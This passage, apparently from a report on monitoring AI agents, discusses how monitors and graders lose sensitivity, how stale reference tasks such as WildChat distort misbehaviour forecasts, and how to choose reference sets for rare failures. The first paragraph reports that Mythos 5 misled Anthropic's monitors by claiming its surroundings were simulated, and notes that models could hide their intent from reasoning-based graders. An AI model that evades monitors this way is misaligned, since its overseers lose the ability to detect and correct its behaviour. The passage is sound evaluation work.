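Even a frozen judge can become less sensitive when the agent changes, as when Mythos 5's repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated misled Anthropic's monitors. Many of OpenAI's graders rely on a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI warns that it may miss some misbehaviour if future models leave out key steps or learn to hide their intent. The measured rate would then fall even if the misbehaviour became more common. Each new agent therefore needs a new random review of its unflagged episodes.

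Reference tasks also become less representative of current use. OpenAI repeated its forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. WildChat differs from recent traffic in more than age, but the result suggests that old tasks remain somewhat useful for comparing models long after the tasks stop giving accurate rates.

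When failures are rare, usually neither the old agent nor the new one will fail on a reference set of ordinary tasks, so the set needs situations in which failures are more common. It is better to choose these by a feature of the situation, because choosing them from the old agent's failures would favour the new agent. For example, the set could include a random sample of all tasks in which a backup fails, whether or not the old agent handled them well.
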